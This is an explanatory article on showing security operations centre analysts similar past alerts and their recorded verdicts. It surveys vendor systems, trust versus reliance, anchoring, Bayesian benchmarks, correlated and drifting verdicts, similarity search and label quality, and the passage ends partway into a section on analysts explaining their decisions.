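# Showing Security Analysts Similar Past Alerts: Effects on Trust, Anchoring and Judgement

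## What analysts are shown about past alerts, and why

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for signs of attack. Most of its work begins with an alert, a notice from an automated detector that some activity may be an attack. Many alerts look alike, so security companies have started to show analysts similar past alerts beside the new one, along with the verdicts colleagues gave them. This could spare analysts from repeatedly investigating the same harmless login. It is less clear whether the history improves their judgement, since it can save them from a mistake or lead them to repeat one.

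### One login alert, from detection to closure

Detectors range from simple to elaborate. *A needle in a stack of needles*, the security company Sophos' account of a 2026 talk by one of its data scientists, describes matches against known bad web addresses, rules that compare a user's action with that user's earlier behaviour, and machine-learning models that each cover a single type of threat. In two weeks, these detectors turned 11.8 trillion logged events into about 2.6 billion alerts. Sophos reduced these to 81,573, or fewer than 50 per customer, through several rounds of grouping, suppression, sorting by severity and automatic closing.

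Very few alerts are attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operation where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. This share, called the base rate, depends heavily on where in the pipeline it is measured. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) reports that 19% of the cases Microsoft's customers had already graded were real attacks.

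Triage is the initial decision to close an alert or escalate it for deeper investigation. "Tier 1" analysts usually make this decision. They are often junior, as *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) notes, and pass harder cases to more experienced colleagues.

*How we built this* (Chen, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2025) describes an awkward case from Expel, a company that monitors other firms' systems. At 2 a.m., the account of Jane Doe, who never logs in after 6 p.m., opens a sensitive database from a country she has never visited. She may be on a holiday she forgot to tell the IT department about, or somebody may have her password.

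A detector compares the login with her usual pattern and creates an alert record. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes these records at Sophos. Each holds a title (for example, "Unfamiliar sign-in properties"), a severity, the time, the customer, and the "entities" involved, such as accounts and machines. The analyst then collects evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months inside a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked regular shifts as tier 1 analysts. Much of the work it describes is searching for information. Analysts looked up an outside address in threat-intelligence services, searched the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, and then traced that machine to a person, while the judgement itself took a small fraction of the time.

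With Jane's login, the analyst would also check what she opened in the database and, if possible, call her. If she answers and is abroad, the analyst closes the alert as benign and writes down why, but if she is at home, the analyst escalates it. At Sophos, about nine in ten triage decisions take between 1 and 16 minutes.

Analysts can record only the verdicts that the system offers. Sophos uses malicious and benign, and an alert that no analyst adds to an investigation is immediately labelled benign. Microsoft has three grades: true positive (a real attack), false positive (a false alarm) and benign positive (roughly, the detector found something real but harmless). SOCs do not agree on what counts as a benign positive, and Freitas and Gharib found that mix-ups involving this grade made up 81% of their grading model's errors. So "benign" in an old record can mean that an analyst phoned Jane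 to check, or saw no reason to. Either way, the closed alert is now a past alert, and its verdict is a recorded outcome that may be wrong and can be shown beside the next strange login.

### Four kinds of history display

A history display is the part of the screen that shows information about past alerts. This can be a list of similar alerts with their outcomes, a count or rate of past outcomes, an action that software recommends based on past decisions, or comments that colleagues left on earlier cases. Products often combine these.

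Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response, part of its Defender security suite, lists up to five similar incidents (groups of related alerts) from the same organisation's previous 180 days. According to Freitas and Gharib, the software turns the set of detectors that fired in the new incident into a short code, then searches for past incidents with the same code and the same suggested grade. If it finds fewer than five, it accepts the same code with a different grade, and then looks for incidents with a similar overall numerical profile. It lists exact matches first. Microsoft's user documentation describes a "Similar incidents" tab, which teams can use to classify the new incident and review what colleagues did about the old ones.

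The search puts incidents with the same suggested grade first. When all five agree with the software's suggestion, that is partly because of this ordering, so an analyst should not treat them as five independent pieces of evidence.

In Microsoft's own figures from 2024, its security researchers judged 94% of a sample of the system's retrieved incidents relevant, and 89% of customers' responses to the recommendations were positive. Neither figure measures whether analysts reached more correct verdicts. *Introducing TITAN-Powered Recommendations in Security Copilot Guided Response* (Zeevi, 2025) announced the addition of real-time threat intelligence. Microsoft also sells Sentinel, a monitoring and case-management product. It shows a longer list of up to 20 similar incidents from a 14-day window, each with its last owner, the reason it counts as similar and, if it is closed, the reason for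 closing it.

AACT, the system that Turcotte and colleagues built at Sophos, boils the past down to rates. It sorts alerts into categories by the attack behaviour that they point to. For each new alert it then calculates

investigation rate = alerts in the category that analysts investigated ÷ all resolved alerts in the category

over the last 1, 7 and 30 days, once for that customer and once across all customers. If analysts resolved 40 unfamiliar sign-ins at Jane's employer last week and investigated 6 of them, the weekly rate is 15%. AACT computes similar rates for malicious labels and for each entity in the alert, where it keeps the highest value, so a single recently compromised account is enough to push an alert up. A machine-learning model combines the rates with a few facts about the alert into a probability, which the analyst sees as a threat score from 0 to 10 with the main reasons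 underneath. One alert in the paper scored 9.2 because analysts had investigated a high share of similar alerts, both at that customer and elsewhere, and many alerts that involved the same entities.

If nobody has resolved an alert of that category in the window, AACT sets the rate to zero, the same value it would have if analysts had dismissed hundreds of them. The model has other inputs that help distinguish the two cases, such as the time since the category last appeared, but an analyst shown only the 0% would not have that information.

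AACT also closes low-scoring alerts before any analyst sees them. Turcotte and colleagues report that this cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61% over six months. They estimated a false-negative rate (real threats closed as benign) of 1.36% by having people review a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed. Sophos described a prioritisation model of the same design in its 2026 talk.

Expel's Alert Similarity, launched in February 2022, treats alerts as documents, finds past ones that closely resemble the new one, and also recommends a next step based on what analysts did with those (Whalen and Silberman, 2022, *How Expel's Alert Similarity feature helps our customers*). *Detecting Similar Security Alerts at Expel*, also by Whalen and Silberman, describes a measure of overlap that divides the number of terms two alerts share by the number of distinct terms in both together. Two alerts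 that have 10 distinct terms between them and share 8 would score 0.8. Expel first ran the feature invisibly and compared its suggestions with what analysts decided. This was a sensible precaution, but it measures agreement with analysts, who may be wrong.

In Expel's early test on about 40,000 alerts, only 5–6% had similar neighbours, which is surprisingly low for a product based on the idea that alerts repeat. Four years later, Godgart, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *New Ruxie AI power-up*, write that a large portion of Expel's daily queue looks almost exactly like cases its analysts have already closed. Both statements may be true, since the newer system compares alerts differently, but the share of alerts with a match evidently depends heavily on what counts as "similar".

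That newer system, the "precedent engine", combines three of these kinds. It shows the analyst the nearest past cases and how colleagues closed them, a count such as "9 of 10 nearest neighbors were benign", a suggested classification (benign, malicious or unknown) and a note on what would change that classification. When the match is weak, the engine defaults to escalation. Expel says the engine wrongly suppresses under 1% of real threats.

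Comments are the least automated kind of information analysts see about past alerts. In Sentinel, an analyst can open a similar incident from the list and read its activity log, which contains colleagues' comments and a record of each action. Moogsoft, whose tool is for IT operations rather than security, tells users that comments are "key to understanding how a past incident was resolved". A comment can include the reason for a verdict, which the verdict alone doesn't show. If a comment reads "Benign, Jane is in Lisbon until Friday", a later analyst can see that the explanation only holds until Friday.

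### Reasons to show the past, and the worry about it

Speed is the reason vendors emphasize most. Godgart and colleagues point out that, without being shown similar alerts, an analyst who thinks they have seen an alert before has to search closed tickets and raw logs to confirm it. Past alerts also tell analysts about cases they may not know about. In an example from Whalen and Silberman, analysts discover on Monday that a phishing attack has captured the password of Chris in accounting. On Thursday night, a different analyst gets a similar alert about Alice. Chris's case is highly relevant, but this analyst may never have heard of it. The problem is worse at a company like Expel, whose analysts constantly switch between customers and tools.

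Some of the missing knowledge is specific to one organization. Banstola and colleagues found that triage at the university required formal procedures and familiarity with its systems, users and recurring alert patterns. Most analysts there were students who stayed for one or two years, so that familiarity is lost when they leave unless someone records it. Customers also have their own preferences. For example, an Expel customer might want unwanted programs filed as policy violations, and the suggestions adapt after analysts have filed them that way for a while.

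Similar past alerts can also help check whether verdicts are consistent. Expel looks for clusters of similar alerts that ended with different verdicts and sends them to a second reviewer. This use seems to me too obvious to need defending, and it doesn't require showing the triaging analyst anything.

A busy analyst who sees nine benign verdicts may close the tenth alert without investigating it. Godgart and colleagues themselves caution against simply accepting a past verdict, but they give no figures on how often analysts do so. Researchers have studied this kind of influence by showing system administrators their colleagues' decisions, but few experiments involve security staff. A past verdict can also be correct for the old alert but wrong for a new one. Turcotte and colleagues note that the same internet address may be malicious for a short time and benign at others. *REFINE* (2026),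 a proposal for triage software that adapts over time, stresses that the criteria for triage also change.

Copying also compounds. If an analyst sees nine benign verdicts and copies them, the next analyst sees ten, but the tenth adds no new evidence. Turcotte and colleagues guard against AACT learning from its own decisions by removing the alerts it closed from its training data. Verdicts copied by analysts can't be identified and removed in the same way unless the system also logged what each analyst saw.

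### Trust, reliance and anchoring

Research on AI-assisted decisions distinguishes trust from reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. In triage, trust is the analyst's belief that the detector or its recommendation is right. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, so an analyst who rates the unfamiliar-login detector 6 out of 7 for dependability is reporting trust. Reliance is whether the analyst follows or overrides the automated judgement. An analyst who escalates Jane's login because its threat score is 9.2 is relying on that score. Analysts may distrust a tool but follow it anyway because 200 alerts are waiting.

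Over-reliance means following an automated judgement or a recorded outcome when it is wrong. For example, the software recommends closing Jane's alert and the analyst closes it, although an intruder has her password. Under-reliance means rejecting a judgement or outcome that is right, as when the software correctly recommends escalation but the analyst closes the alert because that detector has raised false alarms all week. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces both ideas to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

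A rate of agreement cannot separate good reliance from bad. In the university SOC, analysts reused an AI assistant's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, but whether such heavy reliance was deserved depends on how often the output was right. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so the effect sizes may not transfer to security analysts, though the definitions readily do.

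Anchoring means staying closer to the first value or verdict seen than later evidence warrants. Suppose the analyst first reads "9 of 10 benign", then finds that Jane's account began forwarding her mail to an outside address minutes after the login. This should make the analyst much less confident that the alert is benign. An anchored analyst only shifts from "benign" to "probably benign" and closes the alert, but would have escalated it had they not seen the count first. The count is evidence and deserves some weight, but an anchored analyst gives it too much after better evidence arrives.

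An analyst using a history display can trust both the detector that raised the alert and the recorded outcomes of past alerts, and trust in one can rise as trust in the other falls. Suppose Jane's login appears beside ten earlier unfamiliar sign-ins, all closed as benign. The analyst may reasonably conclude that this detector raises a lot of false alarms, and trust it less. The same ten verdicts are also a reason to close the new alert, so the analyst relies more on the record. If the login was an attack, closing the alert was both under-reliance on the detector and over-reliance on the record. A questionnaire with only the question "how much do you trust the system?" would not distinguish between the two.

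The grades given to past alerts also affect what they show about the detector. Ten benign positives count against it far less than ten false positives, because in the benign cases it did find unusual logins. When the software bases its recommendation on the past alerts, as Expel's does, an analyst who sees "benign" suggested above nine similar alerts graded benign is seeing the same evidence twice.

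## Working out how much past outcomes should count

An analyst who still thinks a login is harmless after reading a list of benign verdicts may be anchored, or the list may be good evidence. Telling these apart requires a benchmark, which is the belief a person would hold if they gave each piece of evidence its proper weight.

Past outcomes deserve some weight because they are evidence about the base rate. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a team can err by ignoring either the base rate or the alerts. Few users are hackers, so a team that acts on every alert spends much of its effort on false alarms, while one that ignores the alerts gets no benefit from its detector. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that because attacks are so rare, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor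 in a detector's performance. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of how low that rate needs to be. Hiding past outcomes from analysts to keep them unbiased would therefore deprive them of evidence they need.

### Twenty past alerts and one new fact

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the screen shows 20 past alerts similar to Jane Doe's login. Colleagues investigated each one separately and got each one right: 19 were benign and 1 was malicious. The raw attack rate is 5%, but 20 alerts are a small sample. A common correction is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every attack rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any outcomes come in. In practice this means adding one imaginary malicious alert and one imaginary benign alert to the counts:

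(1 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) = 2/22, or about 9%

*Behavioral Basics*, a tutorial on security decisions, applies the same calculation to software updates. It starts with a belief equivalent to having seen 7 updated machines and 3 outdated ones, then adds a check that found 85 of 110 machines updated. The combined estimate is 92 out of 120, or 77%.

The analyst then discovers, as in the earlier example, that Jane's account has started forwarding her mail. Assume this is ten times as likely after an attack as after a harmless login. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds:

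odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack, so 2/22 becomes 2 to 20, or 1 to 10. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if there was an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if there wasn't. Here it is 10, and multiplying the odds by it gives 1 to 1, so the benchmark is now 50%.

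An analyst who ignores the history starts from even odds, multiplies by 10 and estimates 91%, while one who relies on it too heavily might estimate 15%.

The likelihood ratio compares how often intruders forward mail with how often ordinary travellers do. An analyst who has cleaned up after many break-ins knows the first rate but may not know the second. If 60% of intruders and 6% of travellers set up forwarding, the ratio is 10. If 30% of travellers do it, the ratio is only 2 and the final estimate is 17%. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, treats overlooking the second rate as a separate base-rate mistake. Experiments going back to around 1980 have found that people judge a common cue a stronger predictor than a rare one, even when both predict equally well.

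There is plenty of laboratory evidence that people underuse the ordinary base rate too. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) discusses a problem in which 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Green. The odds that it was Green are 15 to 85 multiplied by 80 to 20, which gives 12 to 17, or a probability of 41%. Across three studies with 147 people, the median answer was 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) found milder neglect. Its participants gave the base rate an average weight of 0.45, where 1 is correct and 0 means ignoring it, and only 12.44% of their predictions matched Bayes' rule. An analyst who applied a weight of 0.45 to the log of the odds would put Jane's login at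 about 78%.

People don't always err in this direction. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. It also found that people gave several signals less weight than one signal that justified the same conclusion. None of these experiments tested security analysts with a history display. Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore base rates because they consider them irrelevant to the case at hand. Twenty similar logins at the same company look very relevant, so a history display could well lead analysts to give past outcomes too much weight.

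### When 19 verdicts are worth one

The 9% estimate relied on 20 separate investigations. Suppose instead that one analyst checked the first harmless login, and colleagues who saw that verdict on their screens copied it 18 times. The 19 closures then provide only as much evidence as one investigation. Counting one benign and one malicious outcome gives a starting estimate of (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 50%, and the mail forwarding raises it to 91%. The analyst who ignored the history also said 91%, and is right when the record is copied, though only by accident.

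Many records will fall between copies and independent checks. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which is about evidence for consciousness in AI, cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who checks a newspaper story by buying another copy of the same paper. Two newspapers that rely on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one, but not as good as independent reporting. Past verdicts can share a source in the same way. Five analysts may each have examined their own alert, but all trusted the same reputation service when it listed an address as safe.

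*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, uses an "effective count" for such cases. In its model this works out as

effective count = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The 19 closures all count if the correlation is 0, and count as one if it is 1. A correlation of 0.2 reduces them to about four, which would put Jane's login at 28% before the forwarding and 80% after it. These figures are rough because the model is for numerical measurements rather than benign-or-malicious verdicts, but even a modest amount of shared evidence clearly makes a long list of closures count for much less.

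### Counting the same evidence twice

Even when the 20 past investigations are independent, an analyst can count the mail forwarding twice if the search tool chose those alerts because they also involved forwarding. The past outcomes then already reflect the attack rate among logins followed by forwarding. Every alert in the group has forwarding, whether benign or malicious, so the likelihood ratio within the group is 1 and the estimate should stay at 9%. Multiplying the odds by 10 anyway would wrongly raise it to 50%.

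To avoid this, the analyst has to know what the search matched on. If it compared only the detector and the alert's title, the forwarding is new evidence and should count in full. If it favoured alerts with forwarding but didn't require it, the right ratio is in between.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model people who make this kind of mistake with AI recommendations. These people treat the recommendation as independent of what they already know, even though both draw partly on the same sources. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with the recommendation, since they could ignore it, but the people in the model can. When the overlap in sources is small, the recommendation still helps. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a quite accurate one helps. When it is large, either the person or the AI would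 always do better alone than the person does with AI help.

This mathematical result assumes double counting and doesn't measure how often it happens. But the overlap can be very large in a display like Expel's, where the recommendation comes from the past alerts listed beside it.

### Why old outcomes lose value

Security researchers use the term "concept drift" for changes over time in what alerts look like and which ones are attacks. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that this drift makes a detection model worse after a company starts using it. A list of old verdicts also becomes less reliable as alerts and attacks change.

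The base rate can change a lot. In *STRAL*, Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues (2026) used a research dataset in which attack-related alerts rose from 0.20% of the earliest portion to 1.17% of the latest. They warn that this alone doesn't prove drift, because the way they divided the data also affects the rates. Attack-related alerts also came in bursts. When the researchers cut the latest portion into ten stretches, four of them held 5,678 of the 5,721 attack-related alerts and four others held none. An analyst at the end of the eighth stretch would have seen no attack-related alerts in the last three stretches, but the next two were among the four that held nearly all of them.

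Defenders also change their detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, engineers often add an exclusion, which stops it from raising an alert in a particular circumstance. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Where an exclusion depended on a file's path, an attacker without special privileges could satisfy it 64.1% of the time just by choosing the right filename. Exclusions are rules rather than verdicts on single alerts, and an old one isn't necessarily bad. But each began when somebody decided that a pattern was harmless, and people rarely went back to check that decision.

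An exclusion also makes the older record unrepresentative. Suppose 15 of the 19 benign logins came through a company VPN that engineers have since excluded. Logins like those no longer raise alerts, so their outcomes don't help an analyst judge the logins that still do. Leaving them out gives 4 benign outcomes and 1 malicious one, for a starting estimate of 2/7, or 29%. Accounting for the forwarding raises the estimate to 80%.

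### When escalation pays

Whether to escalate depends on costs as well as probabilities. If p is the probability of an attack, escalation pays when

p × cost of a missed attack > (1 − p) × cost of a needless escalation

Rearranging this gives the threshold that Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use:

threshold = cost of a needless escalation ÷ (cost of a needless escalation + cost of a missed attack)

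If a missed attack does 50 times as much harm as a needless escalation, the threshold for escalating is 1/51, or about 2%. Jane's login has a 9% chance of being an attack before the analyst finds the mail forwarding, so the analyst should escalate it at that point. Closing it would do as much harm, on average, as 4.5 needless escalations, compared with 0.9 for escalating it.

At these costs, even an entirely benign history may not be enough on its own to justify closing an alert. With a uniform prior, 20 benign outcomes out of 20 still leave a 4.5% chance of an attack. It would take 50 independent benign outcomes and no malicious ones, which is far more evidence than a display reading "9 of 10 benign" provides.

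Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their approach in a simulation that weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gave a threshold of about 9%. With one of their two detection models, missed attacks fell from 27,400 under the usual 50% threshold to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. They also corrected the model's probabilities and escalated uncertain cases, so the lower threshold wasn't the only cause of the change. No analysts took part, and attacks were common in the data. In a real queue, where attacks are rare, a low threshold could produce far more needless escalations for every attack caught.

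The harm of a needless escalation relative to a missed attack isn't fixed either. If analysts escalate every alert with a 9% chance of being an attack, senior colleagues get about ten harmless logins for each attack. Once those colleagues are overloaded, every needless escalation delays other work, which makes it more harmful and raises the threshold for escalating.

### Measuring anchoring, and where the benchmark fails

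Given a benchmark, researchers can measure anchoring on the history as the gap between how far the analyst's belief moved and how far the benchmark moved. They would ask for a probability after the analyst reads the history and again after the analyst sees the mail forwarding. The benchmark goes from 9% to 50%, so an analyst who goes from 9% to 15% has moved 6 percentage points instead of 41, a gap of 35 points. Percentages are compressed near 0 and 100, so odds give a fairer comparison. The benchmark odds rose by a factor of 10 and the analyst's by about 1.8, which is a quarter of the warranted change on a logarithmic scale.

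The first question matters because it records the analyst's starting estimate. An analyst who went from 2% to 15% multiplied the odds by almost nine and is hardly anchored at all. This analyst disagrees with the benchmark about the history, not about the forwarding. *Behavioral Basics* recommends writing down a belief before looking at new data, which would also give researchers that estimate.

Even with both answers, researchers can't tell why an analyst changed an estimate too little. Shavit notes that people may give the starting estimate too much weight or the new evidence too little. An analyst who thinks many travellers forward their mail will treat forwarding as weak evidence and so look anchored. Researchers should therefore also ask how strong the analyst thinks the new evidence is.

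Many experiments only record what people chose. For these, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It splits the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. Applied to past verdicts, the same split would distinguish between two analysts who each override the record a fifth of the time, one when the evidence calls for it and the other more or less at random.

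Guo and colleagues also measure errors by how much harm they do, which matters for Jane's login. With a 2% threshold for escalation, analysts who put the chance of an attack at 15%, 50% or 91% should all escalate it, so the anchoring does no harm. If a missed attack were only three times as bad as a needless escalation, the threshold would be 25%, and the anchored analyst, at 15%, would wrongly close the alert.

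The benchmark is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it, and a SOC often has poor estimates of these. Even the meaning of "malicious" may be unclear. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, examined 115 million alerts from an American supercomputing centre and linked 0.01% of them to successful attacks and at least 27% to failed attempts. Counting the failed attempts as malicious makes the base rate at least 2,700 times higher. *REFINE* adds that recorded verdicts reflect an organisation's own priorities and tolerance for risk, and that two analysts can legitimately label the same alert differently. The 9% may therefore be a better estimate of how often colleagues call such a login malicious than of how often it is an attack.

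The uniform prior is also debatable. Suppose the SOC's wider records show that 1% of sign-in alerts are attacks, and the analyst gives this as much weight as 100 past alerts. The starting estimate becomes (1 + 1) ÷ (100 + 20), or 1.7%, which is just below the escalation threshold. Accounting for the forwarding raises it to 14%. With this prior, the analyst who said 15% and seemed to be relying too much on the history is almost exactly right.

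Even with the uniform prior, the true attack rate remains uncertain after 20 outcomes. There is a 90% chance that it lies between 1.7% and 20.7%, and those two rates lead to final answers of 15% and 72%. In an experiment, researchers can build the alerts and set the probabilities, so they know the right answer. In a working SOC, they would do better to calculate the benchmark under several reasonable assumptions, and to call an analyst anchored only if the analyst's change of mind is too small under all of them.

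## Selecting past alerts and checking their recorded outcomes

The 9% starting estimate for Jane Doe's login was based on the assumption that the 20 past alerts were comparable to hers and that their verdicts were right. How comparable they are depends on the software's search method. The verdicts' accuracy depends on what colleagues checked before closing those alerts, perhaps months ago and perhaps in a hurry.

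### How software finds similar alerts

The software describes every alert by a list of features, such as the detector that raised it, the hour, the country and whether the device is new. To compare the current alert with a past one, it uses a formula that turns the differences between their lists into one number, called the distance. It then shows the k past alerts with the smallest distances, along with their recorded outcomes. The designer or the analyst picks k.

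A common distance is

distance = √(w₁ × (difference in feature 1)² + w₂ × (difference in feature 2)² + …)

where each w is the weight of a feature. The choice of units and weights matters a lot. Suppose Jane's login came 8 hours after her working day ended and 2,000 km from her office. Past alert A also came 8 hours late, from 1,500 km away. Past alert B came during working hours, from 1,990 km away. With equal weights on hours and kilometres, B is far closer (a distance of about 13, against 500 for A), although it happened in the middle of the day. If the designer divides hours by 12 and kilometres by 10,000, A becomes the closer one (0.05 against 0.67).

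Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response starts with the simplest definition of similarity, which is that the same detection rules fired. Freitas and Gharib report that 98% of incidents got at least one match. The matches were less relevant for small organisations, which have little history, and for incidents with hundreds of alerts, which are rare. But a precedent could help an analyst most in a large and unusual incident. For Jane's login, matching on the rule finds other unfamiliar logins, whether the person was on holiday, had a new phone or had their password stolen.

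Software can also match alerts on the account, machine or internet address. This would find Jane's own earlier trips, which are more informative than a stranger's. But Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres*, point out that attackers can change their addresses more easily than their behaviour. Matching on an address can also link unrelated systems, for example when all of a company's traffic passes through one proxy server.

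Eckhoff and colleagues therefore left the actual addresses and usernames out of their own system for matching groups of alerts. In a test on simulated attacks, repeats of the same attack step were on average more similar to each other than to unrelated activity. However, for two of the three attack types, there were only two groups to find among 36,681 unrelated ones, and a few of the unrelated groups also looked like close matches, which can be enough to outnumber the real ones.

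Exact names are more useful when no attacker chooses them, as with error codes in a cloud outage. An intruder might choose a filename because it looks harmless. Pan, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *TSG Suggester*, built a tool that finds troubleshooting guides for Microsoft engineers during outages. The tool ranked the right guide first for 48% of 314 incidents when it compared only the meaning of the texts. Adding exact matches on names such as services and error codes raised this to 55%.

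Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, describe a lab recording in which an attacker created a scheduled task, a program that Windows runs automatically, and gave it a name and folder that match genuine Windows tasks. The same set of recordings has 17 other tasks in that part of Windows, all created by machine accounts, but a person's account created this one over the network. A search on names and folders would return the 17 similar tasks. The creator field reveals the attack, but it only helps if the designer included it in the search.

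### Fraud alerts and simulated analysts

Two alerts can have nearly identical features even though the detector treated them differently. For example, a fraud model might first check whether a payment is over $10,000, and would then apply different rules to payments of $9,900 and $10,100. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) therefore also tests comparing alerts by how the model reached their scores. It uses SHAP, a method that splits a model's score into the contribution of each feature. Two alerts are similar in this sense if the same features pushed their scores up or down by similar amounts.

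They compared four distances:

- Feature values, with every feature weighted equally
- SHAP values, meaning the contributions instead of the features themselves
- Feature values, weighted by how much each feature matters to the model on average
- Feature values, weighted by how much each feature matters for the alert in question

The display is a scatter plot. Each dot is a past case, coloured by its true outcome, and more similar cases are closer together. The software can use one distance measure to pick the cases and another to arrange them.

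To test this without recruiting people, Weerts and colleagues simulated an analyst who looks at the plot and gives closer neighbours more say:

confidence that the alert is real = sum of 1/distance over the real neighbours ÷ sum of 1/distance over all neighbours

Suppose an alert has one malicious neighbour at a distance of 0.25 and four benign ones at a distance of 1. The malicious neighbour has a weight of 4, the same as the four benign ones combined, so the analyst's confidence that the alert is malicious is 50%. An analyst who just counted neighbours would say 20%.

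The researchers used real fraud data from a large Dutch bank and three public datasets, Adult, Phoneme and Churn. They trained a model on older data, ran it on newer data, and treated the cases it flagged as alerts. They then ranked these alerts by the simulated analyst's confidence and by the model's confidence, and checked which ranking put more of the real cases near the top. They repeated this with between 1 and 500 neighbours.

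The simulated analyst mostly beat the model's confidence on the fraud data, Phoneme and Churn. On Adult, the analyst did worse on average and did better only within a narrow range of k, the number of neighbours. On Phoneme and the fraud data, the analyst typically needed at least about 20 neighbours to beat the model. Counting outcomes without considering similarity gave the worst result on all four datasets. Comparing the model's reasons worked best on every dataset except Churn.

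Twenty neighbours is four times as many as Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response shows. More recent work supports short lists for finding a single document. Pan and colleagues' tool ranked the right guide first 55% of the time and in the top five 82% of the time, so they recommend showing five. Their engineers can stop once they find a guide that fits. But an analyst who wants to know how often similar alerts are real needs a sample, and five cases is a very small one. A display could serve both purposes by showing a few cases to read and a count based on many more.

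The simulated analysts can't show anchoring, which requires a verdict followed by new evidence. They take in all the neighbours at once and apply the same formula every time, so no evidence arrives after the verdict. The simulation establishes that the neighbours contain useful information about which alerts are real. Human analysts may use that information badly, or improve on it with knowledge that isn't in the data.

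Weerts and colleagues also showed a working version to four fraud analysts at Rabobank, who thought aloud as they used it. On 7-point scales, the analysts rated it 5.64 on average for usefulness and 5.96 for ease of use. The plot seemed to confirm what they already felt about which fraud rules to trust, which may be partly why they liked it. The test didn't measure whether their decisions improved.

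### How a closed alert becomes "benign"

Weerts and colleagues assumed they knew the true outcome of every past case. They warn that this assumption often fails in areas like money laundering, and recommend giving unverified cases a different colour.

It often fails in a SOC too. Suppose three of Jane's colleagues triggered the same kind of alert last month. One analyst had 200 alerts waiting and closed the first after a glance. Another guessed that the second user was on holiday and didn't call to check. The last analyst copied the earlier verdicts on the screen for the third alert. All three alerts were recorded as "benign". If one of these logins was an attack, nobody may ever find out, because closing the alert ended the investigation.

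Alerts are often labelled "benign" only because nobody has found an attack. Even research datasets use the label this way. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) labels an alert as attack-related if it matches a documented step of a staged attack, and labels all the others benign. This is reasonable in a lab, where the researchers know what the attacker did, but a SOC has no list of the attacker's steps to check alerts against.

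Combining records can also hide attacks. When the alerts in one incident have different grades, Microsoft's software gives the incident the majority grade before training its model, and treats ties as real attacks. An incident with one malicious alert and two benign ones therefore gets a benign grade.

Recorded outcomes also reflect the habits of whoever records them. Liu and Wang examined GUIDE, a dataset published by Microsoft in which customers' own analysts graded 707,108 incidents at 5,340 organisations. Knowing which organisation an incident came from removed about two thirds of the uncertainty about its grade (1.03 of 1.50 bits). Several large organisations gave every incident the same grade. Looking up how an organisation had previously graded incidents from the same detector predicted its grade for a new incident with 91% accuracy.

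The 91% measures how often the lookup matched the recorded verdicts, which doesn't prove that past verdicts are a good guide. At an organisation that grades everything as benign, the lookup would be 100% accurate even if half the incidents were attacks. Liu and Wang concluded that the grades reflect each organisation's policy, and dropped their plan to test their own triage software on them. Testing a history display against recorded verdicts has the same problem.

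Old "malicious" verdicts can mislead too. In an example from *REFINE*, analysts rightly escalated alerts about a malicious internet address, but new alerts about it became safe to dismiss once the company's firewall blocked the address.

### Right verdicts without the right reasons

A short written reason would help a later analyst tell a careful closure from a careless one, provided the reason is correct. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested whether 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe could correctly explain their decisions. The researchers also searched 257 documents for earlier work on the question and found only one similar study, which had four analysts.

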